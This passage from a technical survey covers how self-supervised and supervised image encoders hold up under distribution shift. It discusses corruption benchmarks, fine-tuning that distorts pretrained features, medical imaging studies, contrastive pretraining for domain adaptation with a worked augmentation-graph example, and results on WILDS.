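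They then made harder versions by choosing training images so that the source predicted the label. For example, one hospital might supply only healthy tissue and another only cancer. They trained all heads in the table on a tenth of the shifted test data.

| Test | Self-supervised | Autoencoders | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue scans | 89.8% | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| Tissue scans, source predicts label | 80.9% | 83.1% | 73.4% |
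| Satellite images | 29.6% | 22.8% | 35.6% |
| Satellite images, source predicts label | 26.9% | 18.3% | 25.7% |

Self-supervised features scored 3 points higher than supervised features on the ordinary tissue scans, where repeated runs of one method typically differed by 1 to 2 points, and 6 points lower on the ordinary satellite images. When the data were changed so that an image's source predicted its label, the supervised network's performance dropped the most. This fits the argument about shortcuts, although autoencoders did best on the changed tissue scans.

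Shi and colleagues put more weight on shift sensitivity, the drop in accuracy under distribution shift. On the ordinary satellite images it was 37.7 points for the supervised network and 9.1 for the self-supervised ones. But these figures imply that the supervised network scored about 73% on familiar images and the self-supervised networks about 39%. The supervised network's accuracy fell further because it started higher, and it was still more accurate after the shift. A small drop makes a model's performance easier to predict without making the model better.

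### Corrupting the test data, then the training data

*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning? (2022)* found that the answer depends on which data are corrupted. The tests used three alterations, each applied in the same way to a whole dataset:

- **Gamma distortion** replaces a pixel value x with 255 · (x/255)^γ. With γ = 5, a mid-grey of 128 becomes 8, almost black. With γ = 0.2, it becomes 222, a light grey.
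- **Global shuffling** cuts each image into square patches and rearranges them in one fixed order.
- **Local shuffling** leaves the patches in place and scrambles the pixels inside each one.

The measure is the relative fall in accuracy, so a drop from 80% to 60% counts as 25%.

In the first test, the encoders had trained on clean ImageNet images, and only the images in the later task were corrupted. The researchers froze the encoders and classified images from five datasets by nearest neighbours. Two supervised ResNet-50s lost 39.8% and 40.7% of their accuracy on average, while nine self-supervised ones lost between 32.8% (a version of MoCo v2) and 36.5% (SimCLR v2). The gap was widest on photographs of car models, but on CIFAR-10 SimCLR v2 lost as much as one of the supervised networks. Vision transformers ranked similarly. On STL-10, DINO lost 20.1% and MoCo v3 22.3%, while two supervised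 transformers lost 23.3% and 27.1%. The self-supervised encoders kept their advantage when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network.

In the second test, the pretraining images were corrupted, and the result reversed. On CIFAR-10 a supervised network lost 16.7% on average, compared with 20.3% for MoCo v2, 21.1% for BYOL and 25.2% for DINO. Gamma distortion alone cost the supervised network 2.4% and DINO 18.3%. On 100 ImageNet classes, MoCo v2 lost 28.0% over eight corruptions and the supervised network about 11%. (The paper's text gives 6.65% for the supervised network, but the eight losses it lists average 11.0%.)

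The proposed explanation for the effect of shuffling is that it interferes with random cropping, which contrastive learning depends on to make its positive pairs. Cropping works because a crop of a photograph still looks like a photograph. After global shuffling, a crop contains pieces from unrelated parts of the scene, in a layout that changes with the crop's position. A supervised network can learn without augmentation, so shuffling harms it less.

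MoCo scored 82.6% on untouched CIFAR-10 images and 65.4% when one kind of global shuffling was applied before cropping. When the images were cropped first and then shuffled, it scored 77.6%, a loss similar to that of a supervised network treated in the same way. This supports the explanation that the weakness came mostly from a conflict between the shuffling and the way MoCo creates views, which a developer could sometimes avoid.

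Contrastive learning lost less accuracy than supervised learning when the pretraining images were individually intact but the dataset was flawed. Replacing CIFAR-10 with computer-generated copies lowered accuracy by 0.9% on average for MoCo v2 and 7.7% for the supervised network. Making some ImageNet classes much rarer than others lowered it by 0.7% for MoCo v2 and 3.2% for the supervised network, though MoCo v2 was far less accurate to begin with (32.4% against 46.4%).

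The study suggests that MoCo's advantage on corrupted downstream data comes from uniformity, or how evenly the embeddings are spread out. Supervised training pulls the images of each class together, while MoCo keeps them spread out, which may preserve details that help when the images change. Adding a small term to a supervised loss to spread the embeddings raised accuracy on globally shuffled CIFAR-10 images from 39.7% to 44.3%, with no loss on clean images. A term that rewarded less spread lowered it to 37.9%. The experiment used one small network and one small dataset, and the gain of about 5 points recovers only a minority of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

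### Fog, blur and noise at five levels of severity

In *Can Self-Supervised Representation Learning Methods Withstand Distribution Shifts and Corruptions?*, Chhipa, Holmgren and colleagues (2023) tested six frozen self-supervised ResNet-50s on ImageNet-C, which applies 19 corruptions more realistic than fixed shuffles, such as fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. They trained a linear head on each model using clean ImageNet images, then tested it on the corrupted ones.

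The usual score for this benchmark is a network's errors on each corruption divided by those of AlexNet, an older network. A score of 100 means as many errors as AlexNet, and lower is better.

| Method | Pretraining epochs | Error on clean images | Average corruption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV | 200 | 29.5% | 70.5 |
| DINO | 800 | 24.7% | 71.5 |
| Barlow Twins | 300 | 28.2% | 73.8 |
| BYOL | 200 | 28.2% | 73.8 |
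| SimSiam | 100 | 31.7% | 75.8 |
| SimCLR | 200 | 33.1% | 76.0 |

SwAV did best on average, and SimCLR and SimSiam did worst. Apart from SwAV, the ranking mostly follows accuracy on clean images, and the training lengths differ by up to a factor of eight, so the ranking is weak evidence about the objectives.

Errors generally rose with severity for all six methods. The methods formed three clear groups at the mild levels, but at the highest level all had similarly high error rates. Chhipa and colleagues think many of the images at that level would be difficult even for people.

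Self-supervised features compare less favourably with supervised ones here than in the shuffling tests. A supervised ResNet-50 averaged 75.6 over the same 19 corruptions (lower is better), slightly better than SimCLR and SimSiam. It also beat all six self-supervised methods on snow and on fog, where it scored 66 against their 79 to 90. However, a vision transformer trained with DINO beat the DINO ResNet-50 on every corruption at every severity, so the network mattered as well as the training objective.

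### How fine-tuning can spoil good features

The comparisons so far relied mainly on frozen features. In practice, developers often fine-tune the whole network on labelled data, which usually gives higher accuracy on familiar inputs. But Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that it can lower accuracy on shifted inputs.

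"Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" (Kumar et al., 2022) compares fine-tuning with linear probing on ten distribution shifts, including satellite images from new regions and sketches of ImageNet classes, using encoders pretrained with MoCo v2 and CLIP. On average, fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on familiar data (85% versus 83%) but less accurate on shifted data (59% versus 66%).

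Their explanation comes from a network with two linear layers. The first, B, computes the features, and the second, v, is the head, so the prediction is vᵀBx. For a training example x with correct output y, the squared error has the gradient

2 (vᵀBx − y) v xᵀ

with respect to B. Every update to B is therefore a multiple of v xᵀ, which affects the features only of inputs that overlap with x. If an input is at right angles to every training example, its features never change. The head does change, and it adapts to the new features of the familiar inputs.

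Suppose an input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and the pretrained feature is x₁ + x₂. This feature is ideal because the head only has to double it. Although x₂ is 0 in every training example, a linear probe learns the multiplier 2, so it is also right on inputs where x₂ is not 0.

Fine-tuning from a multiplier of 0 changes the multiplier and the feature's weight on x₁ together until their product is 2. With very small training steps, the multiplier ends at about 1.25 and the feature becomes 1.60x₁ + x₂. The resulting model predicts 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which fits the training data perfectly but gives 1.25 instead of 2 for the input (0, 1).

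A smaller learning rate doesn't help, since the example already assumes tiny steps. Kumar and colleagues prove that in their linear setting, stopping early doesn't help either. When the pretrained features are good and the shift is large, fine-tuning does worse than linear probing on the shifted data at every point in training.

Starting fine-tuning with a good head helps. In the example, a multiplier of 2 already fits the training data, so fine-tuning has nothing to change. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole network. Over the ten shifts, this was about 1 point better than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar data and 10 points better on shifted data. Training the probe adds little computation.

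Measurements on the real networks fit the theory. Fine-tuning changed the features of familiar images more than those of shifted ones, and the two-step method changed both 10 to 100 times less. The theory also predicts when fine-tuning should do better than linear probing on shifted data. It could do better with the weaker features of the original MoCo, and it did better when the two datasets were nearly the same, as with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for the same ten classes.

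### Newer encoders, and the same trouble with the head

The encoders in these studies date from 2019 to 2021, and their rankings are now mostly of historical interest. *DINOv3 (2025)* reports results for frozen features with a linear classifier trained only on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no labelled examples of the shifted data. Compared with DINOv2, the best earlier self-supervised encoder, accuracy rose by 10 points on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, 6 on sketches, and 13 on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs. DINOv3 was also the most robust to the corruptions in ImageNet-C. On ObjectNet it came close to PE, an encoder trained on captioned images.

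Frozen self-supervised features can therefore now perform well under distribution shift without a head trained on shifted data, unlike in the 2022 tests on synthetic images. The reason is harder to identify, because DINOv3's much larger training set probably included many drawings and odd viewpoints. The comparison also has no supervised network trained on the same images, so it doesn't measure how much training without labels contributed.

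More recent evidence supports the warning about the head. *Stranger Things (2026)* tested recognition of objects that appear without their usual neighbours. A linear head on a frozen DINOv3 encoder scored 23.9 points lower on these scenes than on typical ones. Changing only the head's training images, by pasting objects into other scenes, cut the gap to between 6.0 and 9.2 points, depending on the method. Before this change, the gap was 19.3 points for the first DINO and 21.5 for DINOv2, so newer encoders did not reduce it.

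Full fine-tuning can still hurt performance. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors (2026)* adapted DINOv3 to image forensics, the task of finding edited images. Low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices and keeps the original weights fixed, scored 0.774 on average with the large encoder, compared with 0.681 for full fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues' theory suggests one reason, but this experiment did not test it.

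### New subjects instead of new conditions

Some recent papers use "out-of-distribution" for a different test, in which researchers train a new head for the encoder on labelled examples of a new kind of image. This measures transfer to new tasks, which is easier than classifying the original classes under shift with the original head.

Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026) ran such a test on VISReg, a method descended from VICReg and LeJEPA. VISReg keeps a penalty on the spread of each feature but replaces VICReg's covariance term with one that controls the shape of the whole distribution. The new term uses random projections, as SIGReg does, but sorts the projected numbers and pulls each towards the value of the same rank in a bell curve. Unlike SIGReg, VISReg's penalty still gives a strong training signal when the embeddings have nearly collapsed.

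VISReg was pretrained on ImageNet, and its frozen features were tested on six unfamiliar subjects, including textures, galaxies, aerial photographs and chest X-rays. With a base-sized transformer, it averaged 70.2% accuracy, against 69.6% for DINO and 69.5% for MoCo v3. On ImageNet itself, VISReg was less accurate than DINO (75.7% against 78.2%), so accuracy on familiar data did not predict the ranking on new subjects, though the gaps there were small.

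The amount of pretraining data made a bigger difference. A large VISReg model trained on ImageNet-22K, which is about a tenth the size of DINOv2's dataset, averaged 72.9%, the same as DINOv2, though DINOv2 was 3 points ahead on retina images and VISReg was 3 points ahead on galaxies.

### Tissue samples and photographs of eyes

Researchers can use medical images to test both the features and the classifier's confidence. In *Reliability-Aware Benchmarking of Self-Supervised Learning in Histopathology Under 1–10% Label Regimes*, Koyun, Pingale and colleagues (2026) compared SimCLR, BYOL and a simple masked-reconstruction method, which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. They trained linear probes to find tumours in small patches of breast tissue and to grade prostate cancer, using 1%, 5% or 10% of the labels.

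With a ResNet-18 and 10% of the labels, SimCLR distinguished tumour from healthy breast tissue with an AUROC of 86.9%, and BYOL scored 86.0%. With 1% of the labels, SimCLR fell to 67.6% and varied by about 10 points between runs. The masked method was competitive at 1%, so no method was clearly best in the study. On prostate tissue, BYOL with a ResNet-18 scored 52.4% even with 10% of the labels, little better than guessing, and 71.8% with a larger transformer. The prostate labels are noisy because each patch inherits the grade of its whole slide and may show no cancer itself.

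Features from the breast tissue transferred well to eight types of colorectal tissue, with an AUROC of 94.2% for a new head trained on 10% of the labels. Confidence transferred badly when Koyun and colleagues used a probe's uncertainty to detect unfamiliar tissue. A probe trained on breast tissue scored 24.3% at detecting prostate tissue, with large differences between runs, and a probe trained on prostate tissue scored about 3% at detecting breast tissue. The probes were therefore usually more confident about the unfamiliar organ than about the one they were trained on. The breast probe's failure is more worrying, because the prostate probe's confidence meant little to begin with.

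In the second medical study, *SEEC*, Nahass, Fleishaker and colleagues (2026) assembled a larger dataset of 4.35 million photographs of the area around the eye, taken from public face datasets. They trained encoders on up to a million of them with InfoNCE, VICReg or LeJEPA, and compared these encoders with DINOv2 and MAE, a masked-reconstruction encoder.

In one test with a real shift, they trained a small probe to locate nine points on the eye, such as the corners, in photographs of celebrities, then tested it without retraining on a separate collection of portraits. The table gives the average error in pixels, on images 224 pixels wide.

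| Encoder | Vision transformer | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE, trained on eyes | 4.24 | 10.33 |
| LeJEPA, trained on eyes | 4.42 | 5.16 |
| VICReg, trained on eyes | 4.60 | 4.94 |
| DINOv2 | 5.04 | – |
| MAE | 8.89 | – |

All three transformers trained on eye images beat DINOv2, even though DINOv2 had a far larger training set. InfoNCE was the best of the three objectives with a transformer and the worst with a ResNet, so neither column gives a general ranking of the objectives.

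Nahass and colleagues also classified five groups of eye disease. Frozen DINOv2 features reached 88% accuracy, but fine-tuning the whole network for five epochs lowered this to 40%. The same fine-tuning raised MAE's accuracy from 84% to 89%. DINOv2's drop resembles the distortion that Kumar and colleagues described, but here the training and test images came from the same clinic. The cause may therefore be unsuitable training settings or too little data, as the whole set has only 633 images.

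### Predicting robustness from familiar data alone

Because labelled examples of a future shift are rarely available, a measurement on familiar data that predicted robustness would be valuable. One candidate is how many directions the embeddings use. Nahass and colleagues computed the effective rank

r = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

where λ_i is the variance of the embeddings along the i-th principal direction. Four equal variances give r = 4. If one variance is 3, another is 1 and the rest are 0, r is 16/10, or 1.6.

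The measure is the rank r of the embedding after the projection head, divided by the total number of dimensions. With a transformer, LeJEPA used the space most fully, with a value of 0.73 on new images from the public datasets, but this fell to 0.12 on photographs from a clinic that treats facial conditions. InfoNCE had a lower rank but was better at locating points on the eye and classifying disease, so the highest rank did not identify the most useful encoder.

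Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, report more success with a narrower goal, choosing the most robust checkpoint (saved version of the model) from a single training run. Most of their results come from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with labels.

For each class, they link two images if each is among the other's nearest neighbours in the feature space. They then compute two properties of the resulting network of links. The first, which they call torsion, is the logarithm of the product of the non-zero eigenvalues of the network's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes its links. It grows with the number of ways to join all the points without forming a loop. A triangle has three such ways, and a chain of three points has one. The second is the Ollivier–Ricci curvature of a link between two images u and v:

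κ(u, v) = 1 − W(u, v) / d(u, v)

Here d is the distance between the images in the network, and W is the average distance one would have to move u's neighbours onto v's. If d is 1 and W is 0.5, the curvature is 0.5, which means that the neighbourhoods overlap. If W is 1.5, the curvature is −0.5.

On CIFAR-10.1, checkpoints with lower torsion tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Higher curvature was also associated with higher accuracy (0.68). Shuffling the labels or the features before building the networks destroyed the relationship, so the relationship depends on how images of the same class are arranged.

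Much simpler measurements did as well or better, however. Embedding length had a correlation of −0.91, and a measure of how unevenly the embeddings spread over directions had a correlation of 0.93. The negative correlation for length is consistent with the earlier finding that more familiar images have longer embeddings, because the comparison here is between versions of a network, not between images.

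These correlations may also largely reflect training time. Accuracy usually rises over a run, so any quantity that moves steadily during training will correlate with it. Selecting by torsion gave the most accurate checkpoint, but that was the last one saved, which a developer would probably have chosen anyway. Selecting by curvature alone gave a checkpoint with 71.3% accuracy when another reached 89.8%.

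On corrupted Tiny ImageNet images, the best checkpoint came early, at epoch 40, and the geometric scores picked others that were less than a point worse. Hazratian and Zia present their combined score as a way to rank checkpoints within one run and do not recommend it for comparing unrelated models. Developers therefore can't yet use it to predict whether a self-supervised or a supervised encoder will perform better on images from a new hospital or camera.

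## Contrastive pretraining across two domains

Shi and colleagues found that features that seemed useless on shifted data could become useful when a classifier was trained on a few labelled images from that data. Often nobody has labelled such images, but unlabelled ones are easy to collect. Hospitals, for example, accumulate tissue scans that no pathologist has annotated. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the developer has labelled images from one domain, the source, and only unlabelled images from another, the target, and wants a classifier that is accurate on the target. In the main example below, the source is photographs and the target is sketches of the same kinds of object.

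### Making the domains indistinguishable

Many earlier methods train the encoder to give photographs and sketches indistinguishable embeddings. If a classifier works on photographs, and sketches occupy the same places in the feature space, it should work on sketches too. DANN, short for domain-adversarial neural network, puts two classifiers on top of the encoder. One predicts the class of the labelled photographs, and the other predicts whether an image is a photograph or a sketch. The encoder trains to minimise

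L = L_class − λ · L_domain

where L_class and L_domain are the losses of the two classifiers and λ is a weight. The domain classifier trains to lower L_domain at the same time, so the encoder can keep it high only by removing the differences between photographs and sketches.

The domains can overlap with their classes mismatched. An encoder could put clock sketches on top of butterfly photographs and butterfly sketches on top of clock photographs. This would minimize both parts of the loss, but every sketch would get the wrong label.

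Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, found that a classifier can transfer between domains without their features overlapping. They pretrained an encoder with contrastive learning on unlabelled images from both domains, with no loss term to bring the domains together, and then fine-tuned it on labelled source images. Its accuracy on the target domain was close to or better than that of methods designed for domain adaptation, even though the pretrained features kept the domains separate. On DomainNet, which includes photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches of the same objects, linear classifiers trained to tell apart two domains of the same class had an error of about 8% on the pretrained features, against 14% on DANN's features. On the pretrained features, the error for telling apart two classes within one domain was similar, at 7%.

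### The augmentation graph

To explain this, Shen and colleagues treat images as the nodes of a graph and weight the link between two images by the probability that they form a positive pair. Links can cross domains and even classes, because augmentation destroys information. Colour distortion can make a photograph look more like a sketch, and a crop that keeps 8% of a picture may show an edge that could belong to a clock or a butterfly.

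Their theory requires two things of the augmentations:

- A view is more likely to keep both the class and the domain of its original than to change either one.
- A view is more likely to change only the class, or only the domain, than to change both.

The second condition seems plausible for photographs and sketches, since turning a photograph of a clock into something like a sketch of a butterfly requires changing both style and content.

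For the mathematics, they replace InfoNCE, the loss behind SimCLR and MoCo, with a relative that is easier to solve, the spectral contrastive loss:

L = −2 E[φ(x) · φ(x⁺)] + E[(φ(x) · φ(x′))²]

φ(x) is the embedding of x, x and x⁺ are a positive pair, and x and x′ are independent images. The first term pulls the embeddings of positive pairs together, and the second pushes those of random pairs towards right angles. The best embeddings under this loss come from the leading eigenvectors of the graph's matrix of edge weights. An eigenvector assigns a number to each image such that replacing every number with the weighted sum of the numbers of the images linked to it multiplies them all by the same factor, the eigenvalue.

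### Four images, worked through

Suppose a dataset contains photographs and sketches of clocks and butterflies. A view of an image keeps its class and domain with probability 0.6, changes only the domain with probability 0.2, only the class with probability 0.15, and both with probability 0.05.

The class pattern gives clocks +1 and butterflies −1. For the clock photograph, the weighted sum is 0.6 (itself) + 0.2 (clock sketch) − 0.15 (butterfly photograph) − 0.05 (butterfly sketch) = 0.6. The values for the other three images shrink by the same factor, so the eigenvalue is 0.6. The table lists all four patterns. Its last column uses different probabilities, explained below.

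| Pattern | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Eigenvalue | Eigenvalue, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Class | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Domain | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Mixed | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

These eigenvalues are for a single augmentation. A positive pair involves two, so its eigenvalues are the squares of these, 1, 0.36, 0.25 and 0.09, in the same order.

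With only three dimensions, the encoder keeps the three patterns with the largest eigenvalues and drops the mixed one. The loss scales each pattern by the magnitude of its eigenvalue, so the clock photograph is embedded at (1, 0.6, 0.5), the butterfly photograph at (1, −0.6, 0.5), the clock sketch at (1, 0.6, −0.5) and the butterfly sketch at (1, −0.6, −0.5). The second number encodes the class and the third the domain.

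A classifier trained on the two photographs can use only the second number, because the others are the same for both. That number also separates the sketches correctly. The third number perfectly separates photographs from sketches, so the features encode class and domain on different axes.

Now suppose that a view changes both class and domain with probability 0.25, only the class with probability 0.1 and only the domain with probability 0.05. The mixed pattern has the second-largest eigenvalue and the class pattern the smallest, so the encoder drops the class pattern. The photographs still differ in one coordinate, +0.7 for the clock and −0.7 for the butterfly, and the classifier learns to use it. The signs are reversed for the sketches, so the classifier gets every sketch wrong.

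Subtracting the formulas shows that the class eigenvalue exceeds the mixed one by twice the difference between the probability of changing only the domain and the probability of changing both domain and class. In the first case, this is 2 × (0.2 − 0.05) = 0.3.

### From four images to a general result

Shen and colleagues extend the example to r classes with n images of each class in each domain, linking images at random with four fixed probabilities. If the two conditions hold, r + 1 dimensions are enough, and the bound on the target error falls in proportion to 1/n. The bound is also smaller when changing one property is much more likely than changing both. They also prove that a linear classifier can tell the domains apart in these features. They call the set-up highly stylised because real images aren't linked at random with uniform probabilities.

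*Beyond Separability* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, makes weaker assumptions. It requires only that images form clusters with few links between them, and that a target class has clearly more links to the same class in the source than to any other source class. It no longer sets a minimum on how often augmentation changes the class within a domain. This helps explain a pair of odd results that Shen and colleagues had observed. A classifier trained to tell dogs from cats in photographs works on sketches, and one trained to tell photographs from sketches of dogs works on pictures of cats. A theory that requires links across domains to be stronger than links across classes can explain only one of these results.

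The paper also replaces the usual linear probe. It averages the source embeddings of each class to get a vector b, multiplies b by the covariance matrix Σ of all the unlabelled embeddings, and assigns a new image to the class whose vector Σb has the largest dot product with the image's embedding. The four images show why this could help. If the encoder has a fourth dimension, it also keeps the mixed pattern. When images are scored with the difference between the plain averages of the two photographs, the clock sketch scores 60% as high as the clock photograph, because the mixed pattern counts against it. Multiplying by Σ, which shrinks low-variance directions, raises this to 88%.

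On Living-17, a set of 17 animal classes, this classifier scored 72.0% on the target, compared with 54.7% for a linear probe on the same features and 67.4% for plain averages. On Entity-30, which has 30 broader classes, the scores in the same order were 65.1%, 46.4% and 62.3%. Plain averaging was less accurate than the probe on the source, so choosing between them by source accuracy would have favored the method that did worse on the target.

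### How well it worked on benchmarks

In Living-17 and Entity-30, the source and target domains contain different subtypes of each class. The class "ape", for instance, contains gibbons, orangutans, gorillas and chimpanzees, some in the source and the others in the target. Shen and colleagues also used 40 classes from DomainNet, in all 12 ordered pairs of four domains, and STL-10 as source with CIFAR-10 as target. They pretrained with SwAV on Living-17, Entity-30 and DomainNet, and used a SimCLR model for STL-10 to CIFAR-10.

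The baselines were ordinary supervised training on the source domain, DANN, and SENTRY, a self-training method that labels the target images with its own predictions and trains on them. Each baseline was trained with its usual augmentations and again with the stronger ones from contrastive learning, and the table shows the better result.

| Benchmark | Supervised | SENTRY | DANN | Contrastive pretraining |
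|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, mean of 12 pairs | 37.7% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 44.9% |
| Living-17 | 63.3% | 75.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% |
| Entity-30 | 52.7% | 58.9% | 57.5% | 62.0% |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 53.8% | 55.2% | 75.4% |

The comparison disadvantages contrastive pretraining in one way, because the researchers tuned the baselines on target test accuracy, which developers don't have in practice. The large lead in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because an older adaptation method, DIRT-T, had already reached 75.3%.

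The DomainNet average doesn't show that the better method depended on the target domain. Contrastive pretraining beat DANN from all three sources when the target was photographs, for instance by 67.1% to 52.4% from paintings, but DANN did better in all six cases where the target was sketches or clip art. From photographs to sketches, DANN scored 54.2%, contrastive pretraining 43.8%, and supervised training with the same strong augmentations 42.3%. Pretraining on sketches therefore added little in the photograph-to-sketch case that motivates the theory.

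Unlabelled target images were essential on the other benchmarks. On Living-17, SwAV scored 62.7% after pretraining on source images alone, no better than supervised training, and 75.1% after pretraining on both domains. Adding unlabelled images from further related domains raised accuracy to 82.0%.

### Measuring the links

Nobody can compute the augmentation graph of real images, so Shen and colleagues estimated its weights. They trained a classifier to tell augmented clock photographs from augmented clock sketches and used its error rate to measure how strongly the two groups connect.

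| Data and measuring network | Change class only | Change domain only | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17, network trained from scratch | 21.4% | 36.6% | 19.6% |
| DomainNet, network trained from scratch | 32.9% | 27.4% | 25.1% |
| DomainNet, fine-tuned CLIP | 1.4% | 4.6% | 0.5% |

Changing both class and domain was always hardest, as the theory requires, but the margins are thin when the network is trained from scratch. On DomainNet, the two networks gave different results on whether class or domain is easier to change. For photographs and sketches, the error was 21.5% when only the domain differed and 20.5% when both did, which may be why pretraining helped so little there.

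They then fitted a formula to the DomainNet results:

accuracy ≈ (α/γ)^14.9 · (β/γ)^2.7

where α, β and γ are the measured connections for changing only the domain, only the class, and both, and the accuracy is the gain over the worst source for the same target. It explained 78% of the variation for SwAV, 79% for MoCo v2 and 60% for MoCo v3, but only about 21% on average for the baselines. This is a good fit to data already in hand, with two free parameters and 12 points that come from only six pairs of domains.

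An intervention on the pretraining data gives firmer evidence. On four Living-17 classes, the researchers trained a classifier to predict an image's domain, then pretrained only on the images it classified with the highest confidence, which connect the two domains least. Target accuracy was 4% to 16% lower than after pretraining on random subsets of the same size.

They also checked whether class and domain lie on separate axes. Classifiers for class and for domain had weight vectors with a cosine similarity below 0.02, but this is weak evidence because two random directions in a space of about 2,000 dimensions, the size of a ResNet-50's embedding, are typically about as close to perpendicular. The similarity between class classifiers trained separately on source and target is more informative. It was 0.40 on Living-17 and 0.19 on DomainNet, so the classifiers point in related but far from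 identical directions.

### Limited gains on real-world shifts

The shifts that trouble deployed systems differ from convenient tests such as sketches and subtypes of ape. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) introduced WILDS 2.0, which adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets of realistic shifts, and tested adaptation methods on it. Besides the tissue scans of Camelyon17 and the satellite images of FMoW, WILDS 2.0 includes iWildCam, in which a model names the animal in pictures from new camera traps, and PovertyMap, in which it estimates wealth from satellite images of new countries. Noisy Student in the table is a self-training method. All scores are on the shifted data, and higher is better.

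| Task and measure | Supervised | DANN | Noisy Student | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 82.0% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| FMoW, accuracy in the worst region | 34.8% | 34.6% | 37.8% | 36.3% |
| iWildCam, F1 score averaged over species | 32.2 | 31.9 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| PovertyMap, correlation with true wealth | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

SwAV helped greatly on tissue images, slightly on satellite images of buildings, and not at all on the other two. DANN never beat supervised training. DANN, SwAV and the self-training methods all beat supervised training on the familiar shift from photographs to sketches in DomainNet, so the implementations weren't at fault.

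Part of the explanation on iWildCam may be that its unlabelled images come from cameras other than the target ones. A model could still learn much from those images, since one given their true labels scored 44.0. On text and molecules, where good augmentations are scarce, no method clearly beat supervised training, and Sagawa and colleagues could not apply contrastive pretraining.

### Augmentations designed for the shift

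Qu and Xie (2024), in *Connect Later*, blame the augmentations. Cropping and colour changes are generic, and they may fail to link the same species seen by two cameras. Their remedy leaves pretraining alone and applies "targeted" augmentations during fine-tuning, which imitate the known difference between source and target:

- For camera traps, they cut the animal out of its picture and paste it onto a background from another camera that has seen the same species.
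- For tissue, they vary the colours of the stains, which differ between hospitals.
- For astronomy, where experts have labelled mainly bright, nearby objects, they recompute how each object's light would look from further away.

In every case they trained a linear probe before fine-tuning the whole network, to limit the distortion of pretrained features that Kumar and colleagues described. The table lists scores on the shifted data.

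| Training | iWildCam, F1 | Camelyon17, accuracy | Astronomical objects, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 30.4 | 65.2% | 61.3% |
| Pretraining only | 31.2 | 91.4% | 67.8% |
| Targeted augmentation only | 36.1 | 90.5% | 67.5% |
| Both | 36.9 | 94.9% | 79.9% |

Combining pretraining with targeted augmentation worked best on all three tasks. On astronomical objects it scored 12 points higher than either method alone, though the model there was pretrained to fill in masked measurements instead of to contrast views. On iWildCam nearly all the gain came from the augmentation. Starting from CLIP, which was pretrained on a very large dataset, helped far more. It scored 42.8 with ordinary fine-tuning and 44.2 with targeted augmentation. The Camelyon17 baseline is weak because it uses no augmentation. Sagawa and colleagues' supervised model reached 82.0% with colour changes.

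A small artificial graph shows how the two steps could depend on each other. It has two labelled source images and six target images, and the pretraining augmentations link the source images to the wrong classes in the target. Pretraining alone gets all six target images wrong. A targeted augmentation corrects the link but reaches only two of them, so supervised training with it can still get the other four wrong. With both steps, pretraining connects the target images to one another, and the correct labels spread to all six.

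Whether mismatched links explain the real iWildCam result is less clear. Qu and Xie measured the connections in the same way as Shen and colleagues:

| Dataset | Change class only | Change domain only | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 0.071 | 0.116 | 0.076 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.198 | 0.160 | 0.152 |

In iWildCam, changing both class and domain is slightly easier than changing only the class, which violates one of the theory's conditions. But the gap is tiny, and HaoChen and colleagues later showed that this condition is unnecessary. The other condition, that changing only the domain is easier than changing both, holds by a much wider margin in iWildCam than in Camelyon17, where pretraining worked far better. Also, the iWildCam encoder was pretrained on ImageNet, not on camera-trap images, so a theory about pretraining on both domains applies to it only loosely.

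Targeted augmentation is also limited in practice because a developer has to know what differs between the domains and be able to imitate it. Stain colours and distance in space are well understood, but many shifts are not.

### Adding self-training

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, tested self-training after contrastive pretraining. They pretrained with SwAV on unlabelled images from both domains, fine-tuned on the labelled source, and then self-trained on the same unlabelled target images. Averaged over eight benchmarks, target accuracy was 48.9% for supervised training, 57.0% for self-training alone, 62.4% for contrastive pretraining alone and 67.6% for both. When the labelled and unlabelled images came from the same distribution, self-training after pretraining added less than one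 percentage point.

To find out why, they froze the encoders and compared a linear probe trained on source labels with one trained on target labels, much as Shi and colleagues had done. Contrastive pretraining raised the target-trained probe's accuracy by about 14 points. The source-trained probe was much less accurate than the target-trained one, so class and domain were not fully separate in practice. Self-training closed part of this gap while barely changing the target-trained probe's accuracy.

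Self-training can also make a classifier less accurate on the target domain. In a simplified model that Garg and colleagues analyzed, self-training strengthens whatever features the starting classifier relies on. If that classifier is already fairly accurate on the target domain, training on its own labels leads to a nearly perfect solution. If it relies mostly on features that predict the label only in the source domain, training on its wrong labels makes it worse. Contrastive pretraining helps in this model by giving self-training a better starting classifier.

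## Spurious features in self-supervised encoders

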